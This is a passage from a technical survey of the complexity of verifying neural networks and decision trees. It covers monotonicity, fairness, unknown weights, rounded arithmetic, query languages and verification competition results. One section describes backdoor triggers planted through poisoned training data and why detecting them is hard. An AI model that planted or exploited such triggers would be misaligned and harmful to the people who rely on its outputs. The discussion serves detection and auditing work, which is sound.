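| Is it true that switching a protected feature never changes the decision? | for all inputs | co-NP-complete |
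| Can some setting of certain features, with values from a finite list, force a chosen answer? | there is a setting, for all inputs | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can some setting with arbitrary real values do so? | there is a setting, for all inputs | in Σ₂ᵖ, hardness open |
| Is there a small change to every input that alters its answer? | for all inputs, there is a change | in Π₂ᵖ, hardness open |
| Can weights within given tolerances produce a forbidden output? | there are weights and an input | complete for the existential theory of the reals |

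The property in the first row is *monotonicity*. Wurm notes that regulation requires it in credit scoring, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises.

Reductions from SAT need extra care with real inputs, because a feature can take a value such as ½ that stands for neither true nor false. Sälzer and Lange add units that force each input to be 0 or 1. Wurm's network instead ensures that intermediate values never help. If the feature for a variable p has the value z, the literal p counts as 2z − 1 and ¬p as 1 − 2z, both clipped to the range [0, 1]. For example, z = 0.8 makes p count as 0.6 and ¬p as 0. The network adds up the literal values in each clause, caps each sum at 1, and then adds up the results.

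On a binary input, the total is the number of satisfied clauses. On any other input, it is at most the number of clauses satisfied after rounding each feature to 0 or 1. For a formula with m clauses, the total can therefore reach m if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

To turn this into a question about monotonicity, let g = relu(total − (m − 1)). The network gets one more feature t between 0 and 1, and its output is relu(g − t). If the formula is unsatisfiable, g is always 0, so the output is always 0, which is monotone. If the formula is satisfiable, g is 1 for some input, and raising t from 0 to 1 on that input lowers the output from 1 to 0.

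A similar construction proves the result in the second row, for the property Wurm calls *counterfactual fairness*. Kusner and colleagues introduced the term in 2017 for a broader property, in which changing a protected attribute also changes the features it causally influences, such as income. Wurm's version changes only the protected feature, so it is the real-valued counterpart of the bias query BiasedModel and also misses bias that acts through correlated features.

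Checking either property requires two copies of the network, with inputs that differ only in the feature being checked. Existing verifiers can do this without a new algorithm, but someone has to write the translation.

The third row concerns *backdoors*. An attacker who controls some of the training data can plant a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, that makes the network give a chosen answer whatever the rest of the image shows. Wurm asks whether any setting of a given set of features, called the patch, has this effect on every input. Such a setting is a sufficient reason that uses only features from the patch. For binary features, deciding whether the patch features can be set so that the network accepts for all values of the other features is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

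Wurm's hardness proof starts from a formula ∃u ∀v ψ, where u and v are blocks of variables, and builds the clause-counting network for ¬ψ. The patch consists of the features for u, and the network gives the target answer when the total is below m − ½. A setting of the patch is then a trigger exactly when no values of v satisfy every clause of ¬ψ, that is, when ψ is true for all v.

This proof requires the patch to take values from a finite list, here 0 and 1. Suppose the only clause is p ∨ ¬p, and the patch is the feature for p. Both 0 and 1 satisfy the clause, so neither is a trigger. But at ½ both literals count as 0, so the total is 0 and the network gives the target answer. The reduction therefore fails for real-valued patches, and nobody knows whether detecting such patches is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

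Some backdoor detectors search over continuous values, and Wurm suggests that this could explain why they sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. One artificial formula is weak evidence for this explanation, but it does show that searching over all real values can give a different answer from searching over only the values a pixel can take.

Wurm concludes that detecting backdoors is harder than certifying robustness, because a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier can't be enough to detect them unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This result uses a formal definition of a backdoor that differs from what an auditor would look for. The definition requires a trigger to work on all inputs, so one that works on 99% of them doesn't count. A criminal record does count as a trigger if a bank openly rejects everyone who has one.

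### Unknown weights

All the queries so far treat the weights as known constants. But analog chips store each weight only approximately, and radiation or a deliberate attack can change weights in memory. An auditor may therefore want to know whether some input can produce a forbidden output for some choice of weights within given tolerances.

A unit's weighted sum now contains products such as θ·y, where θ is an unknown weight and y is an unknown value from the previous layer. Linear real arithmetic cannot express a product of two variables, so Sontag's theorem no longer applies. The question belongs instead to the class ∃ℝ (the *existential theory of the reals*), which contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

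Wurm proves that the question is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks without ReLU, in which each unit outputs its weighted sum. If the weights are known, such a network is a single linear function, and solving one linear program answers the query. The hardness comes entirely from multiplying weights by values.

The proof starts from systems of equations of the forms a + b = c and a·b = 1, where each variable must lie in a given interval between ½ and 2. Each variable becomes an unknown weight in the network. The network's only input is fixed at 1, so an edge with weight θ gives the next unit the value θ, which appears as an output. An equation a + b = c is then a linear condition on the outputs. For a·b = 1, two edges share a new weight q, one from the unit with value a and one from the input. They produce the outputs q·a and q, and requiring q = b and q·a = 1 gives a·b = 1.

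The hardness proof requires two edges to share one stored weight, as happens in convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at every position in an image. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is equally hard when each weight belongs to only one edge. Tighter hardware tolerances don't make the problem easier in the worst case. It remains ∃ℝ-complete even if the tolerances shrink as any fixed inverse power of the number of weights.

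Guessing and checking no longer works, as a small example shows. If the input 1 passes through two units in a row that share a weight θ between 1 and 2, the output is θ². The output is exactly 2 only if θ = √2, which cannot be written exactly with finitely many digits. An algorithm can still describe √2 by its equation, but for large systems, no known description of the solution is always both short and quick to check.

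∃ℝ contains NP and lies within PSPACE, but nobody has placed it at any level of the polynomial hierarchy or proved that it lies outside. Wurm's claim that the problem lies outside the hierarchy is therefore unproven. The problem is in NP if each weight can take only finitely many values, as in digital memory. A proof of a "yes" answer can then list the faulty weights and the active units, and a linear program can check the remaining conditions.

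### Rounded arithmetic

Computers round the result of every operation to a format such as 32-bit floating point, and a property that holds for real numbers can fail after rounding. For example, a unit that computes relu(x/2) has a positive output for every positive real x, but in a fixed-point format with eight binary places that rounds down, x = 1/256 gives the output 0.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in 2021 that a verification problem for rounded networks is PSPACE-hard. According to Alsmann and colleagues, many readers wrongly took this result to mean that rounding raises the complexity of verification from NP-complete to PSPACE-complete. Their classification separates the effect of rounding from the effect of the specification language, which the auditor uses to describe the allowed inputs and outputs. *Linear* specifications consist of linear inequalities. *Bit-vector* specifications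 can also apply AND, OR and NOT to the individual bits of a number, for instance to require that its last four bits are 0.

| Arithmetic | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | NP-complete | not applicable |
| Network already rounded | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, fixed-point format given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, floating-point format given separately, constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
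| Exact weights, any floating-point format given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

For a network that is already rounded, each feature of an input takes about as many bits as a weight. A proof of a "yes" answer can therefore list the input, and the auditor can check it by running the network on that input and checking the specification. This takes polynomial time in either language, so both problems are NP-complete.

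The complexity rises to PSPACE only when the specifications use bit-vectors and the number format is given separately, with its width written in binary. A width of one million takes only 20 bits to write, but every input value then has a million bits. A proof that lists the input can therefore be exponentially longer than the problem description. The richer specification language isn't enough by itself, as Alsmann and colleagues' result for already rounded networks shows, although their introduction attributes the rise to the language alone.

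Henzinger and colleagues had proved only the lower bound. Alsmann and colleagues prove the matching upper bound with a machine that reads all the numbers in parallel, one bit at a time, starting with the lowest bit. It stores its position, the carries and a guess of which units are active, which together fit in polynomial memory. Adding two floating-point numbers requires shifting one against the other by the difference between their exponents. If the exponent can be arbitrarily wide, the shift may be too long for the machine to store the bits in between. The exact complexity in this case is therefore open, but it lies between PSPACE and NEXPTIME, the exponential-time counterpart of NP.

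The proof for linear specifications has a gap when the format is given separately, because it relies on there being a suitable input of polynomial length whenever a suitable input exists. The unit relu(x/2) is a counterexample. In a format with f binary places that rounds down, the only positive x with output 0 is 2⁻ᶠ. Writing this number out takes f binary places, which is exponential in the length of the question. The problem may still be in NP, since "2⁻ᶠ" is a short description of the number, but the published argument doesn't prove it.

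This gap doesn't affect an auditor who checks a network in the 8-, 16- or 32-bit format it runs in. The network is already rounded, so verification is NP-complete with either kind of specification.

### How narrow a hard network can be

The number of linear programs depends on the total number of hidden units, so a deep network can be hard to verify even if every layer is narrow. Verification with a single real input between 0 and 1 is easy with one unit per layer and NP-complete with four. Bournez and colleagues proved this in October 2026 and left the cases of two and three units open. If the input must come from a certain finite set of 2ⁿ numbers, three units per layer are enough for NP-completeness, and only the case of two units remains open.

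The reduction from SAT encodes a truth assignment as a single number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. If p is true and q is false, the number is 0.13 in base 4, or 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Binary digits wouldn't work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½ and a ReLU network can compute only continuous functions. With the digits 1 and 3, no valid code lies between ½ and ¾, so the network's output can change gradually there.

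Since the input can be any real number from 0 to 1, the network also has to detect numbers that aren't valid codes. The idea is to apply the following function n times, once for each variable:

- F(x) = 4x − 1 if ¼ ≤ x < ½
- F(x) = 4x − 3 if ¾ ≤ x ≤ 1
- F(x) = 1 otherwise.

If the first digit is 1 or 3, F removes it and shifts the others one place left. Otherwise F returns 1, and the result stays 1. After n steps, the result is 0 only for valid codes. With two variables, 7/16 becomes 3/4 and then 0, while 5/8 becomes 1 and stays 1.

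F jumps at ¼ and ¾, so the network replaces each jump with a very steep slope. These slopes create some false zeros near codes that are too short, and a filter moves these inputs near codes of full length. Three units per layer then evaluate the clauses, and the fourth carries the result of the validity check to the end.

The slopes must be extremely steep because later layers magnify small errors. For 10 variables and 20 clauses, Bournez and colleagues' formula makes each slope about 10⁻⁵⁰⁷ wide, and the corresponding weight takes almost 1,700 bits. These networks are therefore hard to check only in very precise arithmetic. With a single 32-bit input, an auditor could run a network of any depth on all 2³² possible values (about four billion).

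Verification can be hard even when the weights are small. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that it is hard when parameterized by the number of inputs, even for networks with one hidden layer in which each unit has only a few small nonzero weights.

The results also extend beyond ReLU to smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, for which *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves NP-completeness with six units per layer. Exact questions about these functions can involve exponentials, and it isn't known whether an algorithm can always answer them. The theorem therefore allows a margin of error δ. An algorithm only has to distinguish networks with an output within δ of the target region from those with no output within 2δ of it.

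### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network applies the same block of layers repeatedly. *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that blocks with four units per layer can simulate any Turing machine. Deciding whether some starting state reaches a target region within T steps is NP-complete if T is written in unary and NEXP-complete if in binary. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable.

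Input size has a similar effect for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, by Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, studies rounded networks whose layers can add up values over the whole graph. Deciding whether such a network accepts at least one node of some graph is NEXPTIME-complete, but NP-complete if the number of nodes is bounded.

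Transformers don't translate into linear real arithmetic, because attention multiplies values that both depend on the input and its softmax function uses exponentials. For rounded numbers and a fixed input length, deciding whether a transformer accepts at least one input is still in NP, since an accepted input is a short proof.

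## Networks with few inputs and languages that read the weights

All the queries so far are about the function a model computes, so two networks that compute the same function always get the same answers. An auditor who has a network's weights can also ask about its parts, such as whether it has more than a million hidden units, or which units make no difference to a decision. *Query Languages for Neural Networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues) compares two languages, one for each kind of query.

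The *function-only* language adds a symbol F for the network's function to the arithmetic of real numbers. Its variables stand for real numbers, and a query is *linear* if it never multiplies two variables. For a network with one input, the query whether any input between 0 and 1 gets a positive score is

∃x (0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1 ∧ F(x) > 0).

The *weight-reading* language treats the network as a graph with a number on each node and edge. Its variables stand for units, of which there are only finitely many.

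### First-order logic with summation

The weight-reading language is FO(SUM), first-order logic with summation. It has formulas, which are true or false, and *weight terms*, whose values are numbers. The simplest terms are rational constants, the bias b(u) of a unit u, and the weight w(v, u) of the edge from v to u. Larger terms combine these using arithmetic, "if … then … else", and sums over all units that satisfy a formula. Formulas can compare terms and use "there is" and "for all" over units. Division by zero gives the undefined value ⊥, which counts as smaller than every number.

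The function relu(t) is "if t > 0 then t else 0". Suppose a network has one hidden layer and an output unit o, and val(i) is the value of input i. The value of a hidden unit u and the output are then

act(u) = relu(b(u) + Σ_{i: input} w(i, u) · val(i))

out = b(o) + Σ_{u: hidden} w(u, o) · act(u).

Each further layer needs one more term of this kind. To find units that don't matter for a given input, an auditor can compute the output again without unit z:

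out₋(z) = b(o) + Σ_{u: hidden, u ≠ z} w(u, o) · act(u)

Useless(z) = |out − out₋(z)| < ε.

The earlier network for "exactly three of the five features" has hidden units relu(s − 3) and relu(3 − s), where s is the number of 1s. On 11111, the second unit outputs 0 and so doesn't affect the result. On 00000, the second unit outputs 3, and without it the network would wrongly accept.

A unit z in a single hidden layer makes no difference on *any* real input exactly when

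w(z, o) = 0 ∨ (b(z) ≤ 0 ∧ ∀i (Input(i) → w(i, z) = 0)).

In deeper networks, later layers can cancel a unit's effect, so this simple test is not enough.

FO(SUM) is close to SQL, the standard database query language. Evaluating a fixed FO(SUM) query takes polynomial time, and Grohe's *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (2026) places the problem in the smaller class uniform TC⁰. Problems in this class have circuits of polynomial size and constant depth, so the work is easy to divide among many processors.

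### What each language cannot express

Function-only queries cannot count units, since networks of different sizes can compute the same function. They also cannot express some properties of the function itself, such as whether F averages exactly 0 between 0 and 1. To prove this, Grohe and colleagues take two finite sets of numbers and construct a function with an upward spike at each number in the first set and an equally large downward spike at each number in the second. The average is 0 exactly when the sets have the same size, and first-order logic over the real numbers cannot compare the sizes of arbitrary finite sets. FO(SUM) can express the zero-average query for networks of a fixed depth by adding the areas under the pieces of F.

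If the depth is unlimited, FO(SUM) cannot even express F(0) = 0. An FO(SUM) formula can only detect patterns within a fixed distance in the graph. Suppose a network contains two long chains of units. One chain contains a small network A and determines the output, while the other contains a small network B and has no effect on the output. Swapping A and B changes the function the network computes, but a given formula cannot detect the swap if the chains are long enough. A formula whose truth depends only on the function must therefore have the same truth value for A and B. Since A and B can be any two networks, any such formula is either true of every network or false of every network.

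Neither language therefore contains the other in general. The main theorem of Grohe and colleagues is that, for any fixed numbers of inputs m and layers ℓ, every linear function-only query has an FO(SUM) query that gives the same answer on all networks with m inputs and ℓ layers.

### Rebuilding the function from the weights

The difficulty in proving the theorem is that function-only queries range over infinitely many real numbers, while FO(SUM) ranges only over units. But the units divide the real numbers into finitely many pieces. In a network with one input i and one hidden layer, the function can change slope only where some unit's weighted sum is 0. For unit u, this point is

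break(u) = −b(u) / w(i, u).

Between neighbouring breakpoints, F is a straight line, so its highest value on an interval is at an endpoint or a breakpoint. If out(t) is the term for the output on input t, the query whether any input between 0 and 1 gets a positive score becomes

out(0) > 0 ∨ out(1) > 0 ∨ ∃u (0 < break(u) ∧ break(u) < 1 ∧ out(break(u)) > 0).

The quantifier over real numbers has become a quantifier over units. For example, the network

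relu(4x − 1) − 2 relu(4x − 2) + relu(4x − 3) − ½

has breakpoints at ¼, ½ and ¾. Its output is ½ at the middle one and −½ at the other two and at both ends, so the query is true.

For a query with several variables x₁, …, x_d, the proof works in d-dimensional space:

1. Each linear piece of F and each inequality in the query defines a plane (in general, a hyperplane). These planes cut the space into cells, and within each cell the part of the query without quantifiers is either always true or always false.
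2. Further cuts arrange the cells in columns above the cells of a space with one dimension fewer. To find these cuts, the construction projects the intersections of the planes down one dimension at a time.
3. If the innermost quantifier is "there is", a column counts as true if at least one of its cells is true. If it is "for all", every cell must be true.
4. Repeating step 3 removes one variable at a time until a single point is left, marked true or false.

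FO(SUM) can do this because a fixed number of units is enough to identify each cell. For a deeper network, the construction first finds the pieces of F one layer at a time, adding up the functions from the previous layer and cutting each piece where the sum crosses zero. The formula needs a separate step for each layer, so each depth needs its own formula.

### Why this does not contradict NP-hardness

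Verification of ReLU networks with real inputs is NP-complete, even with one hidden layer, yet every fixed FO(SUM) query takes polynomial time. These results are compatible because a function-only query fixes the number of inputs. For example, a formula that contains F(x₁, x₂, x₃) applies only to networks with three inputs. The usual reductions from SAT use one input per variable, so the number of inputs grows with the number of variables, and no single query covers all the resulting networks.

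Grohe calls the polynomial bound remarkable because finding an input with a non-zero output resembles satisfiability, which is already hard for Boolean circuits of depth 3. But those circuits can have any number of inputs. With a fixed number m of Boolean inputs, trying all 2ᵐ assignments takes polynomial time. The bound is surprising because it also holds for real inputs, which are infinitely many and so cannot all be tried.

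The depth has to be fixed as well, since deep networks are hard to verify even with a single input. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026) prove this hardness in *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* for deciding whether the output is ever non-zero.

A FOIL query, by contrast, works for any number of binary features. Grohe leaves open how to design a comparable language for real inputs.

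The method that guesses which units are active and then solves a linear program also takes less work when the network has few inputs. With 100 hidden units there are 2¹⁰⁰ guesses, or about 10³⁰. But 100 units in a single layer can divide a three-dimensional input space into at most 166,751 regions, and only the guesses that correspond to a region need checking. With ten inputs the maximum is about 2 × 10¹³, and with twenty it is about 7 × 10²⁰.

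### The exponent grows with the number of inputs

For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers (ℓ − 1 hidden layers and the output layer) and at most n units per layer, listing all the regions takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the network. This is polynomial for fixed d and ℓ, but the exponent grows with both. As with the number of flips earlier, the question is whether a better algorithm could keep d out of the exponent, so that it affects only a constant factor.

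*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* gives strong evidence that no such algorithm exists. With the number of inputs d as the parameter, deciding whether an ℓ-layer network ever has a positive output is W[ℓ−1]-hard for every ℓ ≥ 2. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on resemble the W(Maj) hierarchy, but use circuits of AND and OR gates. An algorithm with a constant exponent for a problem that is hard for any of these classes would give one for every problem in W[1], which theorists consider very unlikely. If they are right, the exponent of any algorithm must grow without limit as d grows, even for networks with one hidden layer.

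The proof for one hidden layer has to use few inputs, so each input must carry more than one bit of information. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether, in a graph whose vertices have k colours, one vertex of each colour can be chosen so that an edge joins every two of them. The network has one real input per colour, whose value selects a vertex of that colour.

Suppose the red vertices have the numbers 1 and 2, the blue ones have 4 and 8, and the only edge connects 2 and 4. The numbers are chosen so that different pairs have different sums, here 5, 6, 9 and 10. The network adds up three functions, each with narrow peaks of height 1:

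- The first peaks when x is 1 or 2.
- The second peaks when y is 4 or 8.
- The third peaks when x + y is 6.

The total reaches 3 only at x = 2 and y = 4. If the edge were missing, the third function would always be 0 and the total could not exceed 2. Subtracting 2 therefore gives a network whose output is positive for some input exactly when the graph has a suitable choice of vertices. Each peak takes three hidden units, so this network has 15. A network for finding ten connected vertices in a graph with thousands of vertices would need only ten inputs, but many more hidden units.

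For deeper networks, the inputs determine which variables of a formula are true, and the layers evaluate its alternating levels of ANDs and ORs. A network with more layers can evaluate more levels, so the problem becomes hard for higher complexity classes.

The paper also argues, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to d, which would make listing the regions close to optimal. OpenAI and Anthropic have since posted proofs that the hypothesis is false, as described earlier, so the argument no longer supports this bound. The W-hardness result does not depend on the hypothesis, but it is weaker because it would allow an exponent that grows as slowly as log d.

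Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer outputs 0 on every real input takes polynomial time, however many inputs it has. An auditor can therefore check efficiently whether two such networks always give the same *score*, by subtracting one from the other and testing whether the result is always 0. With two hidden layers, deciding whether the output is always 0 is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. Checking whether two networks always make the same *decision* is already hard with one hidden layer, because when one network rejects every input, the check amounts to deciding whether the other ever accepts, which is hard.

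### Recursion for networks of any depth

FO(SUM) needs a separate term for each layer, so no single term evaluates networks of every depth. Grohe and colleagues add recursion and call the extended language IFP(SUM). One rule then evaluates every unit:

value(u) ← if u is an input, its given value; if u is the output, b(u) + Σ_{v: E(v, u)} w(v, u) · value(v); otherwise relu of the same sum.

Here E(v, u) means there is an edge from v to u. All values start as ⊥ (undefined). In each round, the rule applies only to units whose value is still ⊥, so defined values never change. A sum with an undefined term is undefined, so the inputs get their values first, then the first hidden layer, and so on.

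This works only if relu(⊥) is ⊥. Grohe and colleagues define relu(t) as 0 whenever t ≥ 0 is false, including when t = ⊥. Taken literally, their rule sets every hidden unit to 0 in the first round, so the network's output is always its bias. Grohe avoids this by replacing 0 with 0 · t, which is undefined when t is.

Unrestricted recursion can produce enormous numbers. If the first unit in a chain has the value 2 and each later unit squares the value before it, the value after d steps is 2^(2^d). For d = 40, writing it out takes about a trillion bits. IFP(SUM) queries therefore do not always take polynomial time. The *scalar* version of the language prevents repeated squaring by forbidding multiplying two recursively defined values or dividing by one. It can still evaluate networks, because evaluation multiplies recursive values only by stored weights. Grohe and colleagues prove that every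 fixed scalar query takes polynomial time.

Unless P = NP, scalar IFP(SUM) therefore cannot express every linear function-only query for networks of unlimited depth. "Is the output ever non-zero?" is such a query, and it is NP-hard even for networks with one input. Grohe and colleagues conjecture that full IFP(SUM) cannot express all these queries either.

IFP(SUM) also cannot express some easy queries. For example, no IFP(SUM) query can determine, for all networks with one input and one output, whether F(1) is an even natural number. The language has variables for units but none for numbers, so it cannot carry out general calculations on large numbers. This limit remains even if every weight is 0 or 1, because a thousand parallel units with weight 1 can have the same effect as one edge with weight 1,000. If the weights stay small even after merging such duplicate units, scalar IFP(SUM) can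 express every polynomial-time query about the function a network computes.

A more powerful extension lets each step of a query create new elements, such as the pieces of a function. It can express every linear function-only query on networks of any depth with a fixed number of inputs, using a number of steps proportional to the depth. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the depth, so having few steps does not guarantee polynomial time.

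## Evaluating queries in practice

An auditor cannot tell from worst-case theorems how long a query takes on an ordinary trained model. Researchers have timed queries on decision trees of realistic size, and an annual competition tests the programs that verify neural networks.

### Decision trees

Arenas and colleagues wrote a prototype of the polynomial-time algorithm for FOIL queries with one kind of quantifier. They tested it on 24 decision trees trained on random data, with 10 to 350 features and 100, 500 or 1,000 leaves. They ran 60 random queries, each with one to four variables, five times on every tree. On a personal computer with 2 GB of memory, queries took 0.213 seconds on average and never more than 2.5 seconds. The number of features affected the time most, which fits the theory, because more features mean more witnesses to try.

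Trees of this size are realistic, since the best trees for standard datasets rarely have more than 1,000 nodes. Arenas and colleagues also wrote 20 queries by hand for trees trained on student performance data, with up to 400 leaves. One query asks whether the model predicts good grades for any student aged 18 or under who is male or has internet access at home. Natural queries like this took less than a second.

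Age is a number, so the prototype first has to turn it into binary features. If a tree compares age only with 16 and 24, it treats 17- and 19-year-olds the same, but the query can distinguish them because it mentions 18. Together, the thresholds in the tree and the query divide ages into four intervals: up to 16, 17 to 18, 19 to 24, and above 24. The prototype uses four binary features to record which interval an age is in.

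A direct translation can make the tree exponentially larger. With one feature per interval, the test "age at most 24" becomes three tests, one for each of the first three intervals, and the tree needs a separate copy of the subtree after each "yes". Five such tests on one path can produce 3⁵ = 243 copies of the subtree after the last test. The prototype therefore converts the tree into an FBDD, in which the three "yes" edges can lead to the same node. Arenas and colleagues prove that their algorithm still works on the resulting FBDD.

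Another option is to use one binary feature per threshold ("at most 16", "at most 18" and "at most 24"). Each numerical test then becomes a single binary test, so the tree does not grow. Some combinations of these features are impossible, such as "at most 16" but not "at most 18". These combinations do not affect the completion check if the auditor fills in every value that the group's description implies, because each path still open then fits some possible age.

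For a decision tree, a program can find a minimal sufficient reason in polynomial time by dropping features one at a time and repeating the completion check. Finding a smallest one is NP-hard, so a SAT solver is useful. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, by Arenas and colleagues, describes an implementation that translates both kinds of query, among others, into SAT formulas. For an unknown partial instance x, the formula has three variables per feature, one for each of the values 0, 1 and ⊥. To express AllPos(x), it adds a variable for every tree node that some completion of x can reach. The formula requires that the root is reachable, that the children of a reachable node are reachable along any edge consistent with x, and that no reject leaf is reachable. To find the best explanation, the program calls the solver repeatedly, as in the Opt-FOIL algorithm.

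Arenas and colleagues' implementation evaluated queries in seconds on decision trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. They tested it on random data and on images of handwritten digits, each reduced to 784 black or white pixels. On trees with 500 leaves, they found a picture of a 3 whose classification changed when a single pixel turned white, and a picture of an 8 whose classification stayed the same when every pixel changed. Decision trees are an odd choice for images, but the images' many features make them a demanding test of speed. The software handles only binary features.

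### How a complete verifier works

A verifier for neural networks computes bounds on the output and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. As an example, take the network from the previous section,

relu(4x − 1) − 2 relu(4x − 2) + relu(4x − 3) − ½,

with x between 0 and 1. Its highest output is ½, at x = ½. Suppose an auditor wants a proof that the output never exceeds 1.

The simplest method works out an interval for each unit separately. The first unit is at most 3, the second at least 0 and the third at most 1, so the output is at most 3 − 0 + 1 − ½ = 3½. This bound is too high because the first and third units reach their maximum at x = 1, where the second unit is 2 rather than 0.

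*Linear bounds* keep track of how each unit depends on x. If a unit's weighted sum z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

λz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The upper bounds for the first and third units are 3x and x. The second unit has a negative output weight, so it needs the lower bound λ(4x − 2). The output is therefore at most

3x − 2λ(4x − 2) + x − ½.

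This can still reach 3½ with λ = 0 or λ = 1, but with λ = ½ the terms in x cancel and the bound is 1½. α,β-CROWN uses gradient methods to search for good slopes, as training does for weights.

Since 1½ is still above 1, the verifier splits on whether the second unit is active:

- **Inactive (x ≤ ½).** The third unit is inactive too. The first unit's sum now ranges only from −1 to 1, so its upper bound is 2x. The output is at most 2x − ½, which is at most ½.
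- **Active (x ≥ ½).** The first unit is active too, and the third has the upper bound 2x − 1. The output is at most (4x − 1) − 2(4x − 2) + (2x − 1) − ½ = 1½ − 2x, which is again at most ½.

The proof needs only two cases, although three units have eight combinations of active and inactive. If a case remains undecided, the verifier splits it again, a method called *branch and bound*. In principle, this always reaches an answer because the network is linear once every unit is fixed, but the number of cases can double with each split.

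Graphics processors can compute bounds for thousands of cases in parallel, which makes their memory a practical limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports tests on a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 units. The weights occupy about 4 GB, but computing bounds for 2,048 input regions at once needed almost 27 GB. Splitting the work between two processors halved the memory each one needed. During branch and bound, the slopes for individual units took up more memory than the weights.

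### Results from the 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before, when eight teams took part (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

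The 94% is partly due to 1,080 problems about very small sentence classifiers, all of which α,β-CROWN solved. Without them its share is 91%. Results for individual sets vary much more:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
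| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The number of units that can switch between active and inactive within the region the verifier checks matters more, because the verifier never needs to split on the other units. One set of problems in the competition comes from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that more of its units can switch. The new network computes the same function, but its properties are harder to verify.

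Verifiers solved 36 problems on the traffic-sign networks, all by finding counterexamples, and proved no properties. For the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, far more than the competition's winner. But the competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

Counterexamples are often easier to find than proofs. The organisers included a deliberately simple tool that searches for a counterexample by gradient descent and then computes linear bounds without splitting. On the sentence classifiers, it found all 662 counterexamples but only 161 of the 418 proofs. This reflects the asymmetry between NP and co-NP, since a counterexample is a short proof that a property fails, while a property that holds may not have a short proof.

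The best verifier can fail to decide properties even of networks trained specifically to be verifiable. One of the organisers trained six such image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties of each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It failed to decide 5% of the properties overall, and 14% for the worst network. The competition used 60 of these properties, chosen to include many hard ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38.

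GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as VGG-16, the largest network in the competition. A bank's network for loan applications could be much closer in size to the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 units. For a network of that size, it is realistic to get exact answers to "for all" questions within seconds.

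### The questions in the competition

Almost all of these problems have the form "for all inputs in this region, the output is acceptable". The most common is *local robustness*, which requires the classification of a given image to stay the same if each pixel changes by at most a small amount, such as 1/255 of the full brightness range. A problem file describes a counterexample with linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", so it contains a single block of quantifiers. Wurm observes the same of the standard problems in the verification literature.

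A single block of quantifiers can express more than local robustness. In one set of 12 problems, the verifier must decide whether a safety property of a control system holds in every state within given bounds, and α,β-CROWN solved them all. A new file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can describe several networks at once, or several runs of the same network. An auditor needs this to check for monotonicity or bias, or to compare a new model with an old one. The competition included 50 monotonicity problems on collision-avoidance networks, and four verifiers found a counterexample to every one.

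Explanation queries require more computation from a verifier. To find a minimal sufficient reason, an auditor can start with the whole instance and try dropping each feature in turn, calling the verifier each time to check that the answer is still guaranteed. For an image with 784 pixels, this takes 784 calls, or up to 22 hours with a limit of 100 seconds per call. Each dropped pixel can also take any value from black to white instead of changing by 1/255, so many more units can switch. Verifiers may therefore succeed less often on these queries than they did on the competition's small regions.

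Queries that alternate "there is" and "for all", such as Wurm's search for a backdoor trigger, do not fit the competition's format. A program can generate candidate triggers and have a verifier test each one, but the number of candidates may be exponential.

### Compiling a network into a diagram

An auditor with thousands of questions about the same network can convert it into a decision diagram once and then use the fast algorithms for diagrams. The conversion may take exponential time and memory, but afterwards a completion check or an exact count takes a single pass.

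This approach suits *binarised* networks, in which every weight and every hidden unit's output is 1 or −1. Each unit is a perceptron with very small weights. For a unit with 256 binary inputs, a diagram that keeps a running count needs at most 1 + 2 + … + 256 = 32,896 nodes. A program converts the whole network layer by layer, combining each layer's diagrams according to the rule that the next layer computes.

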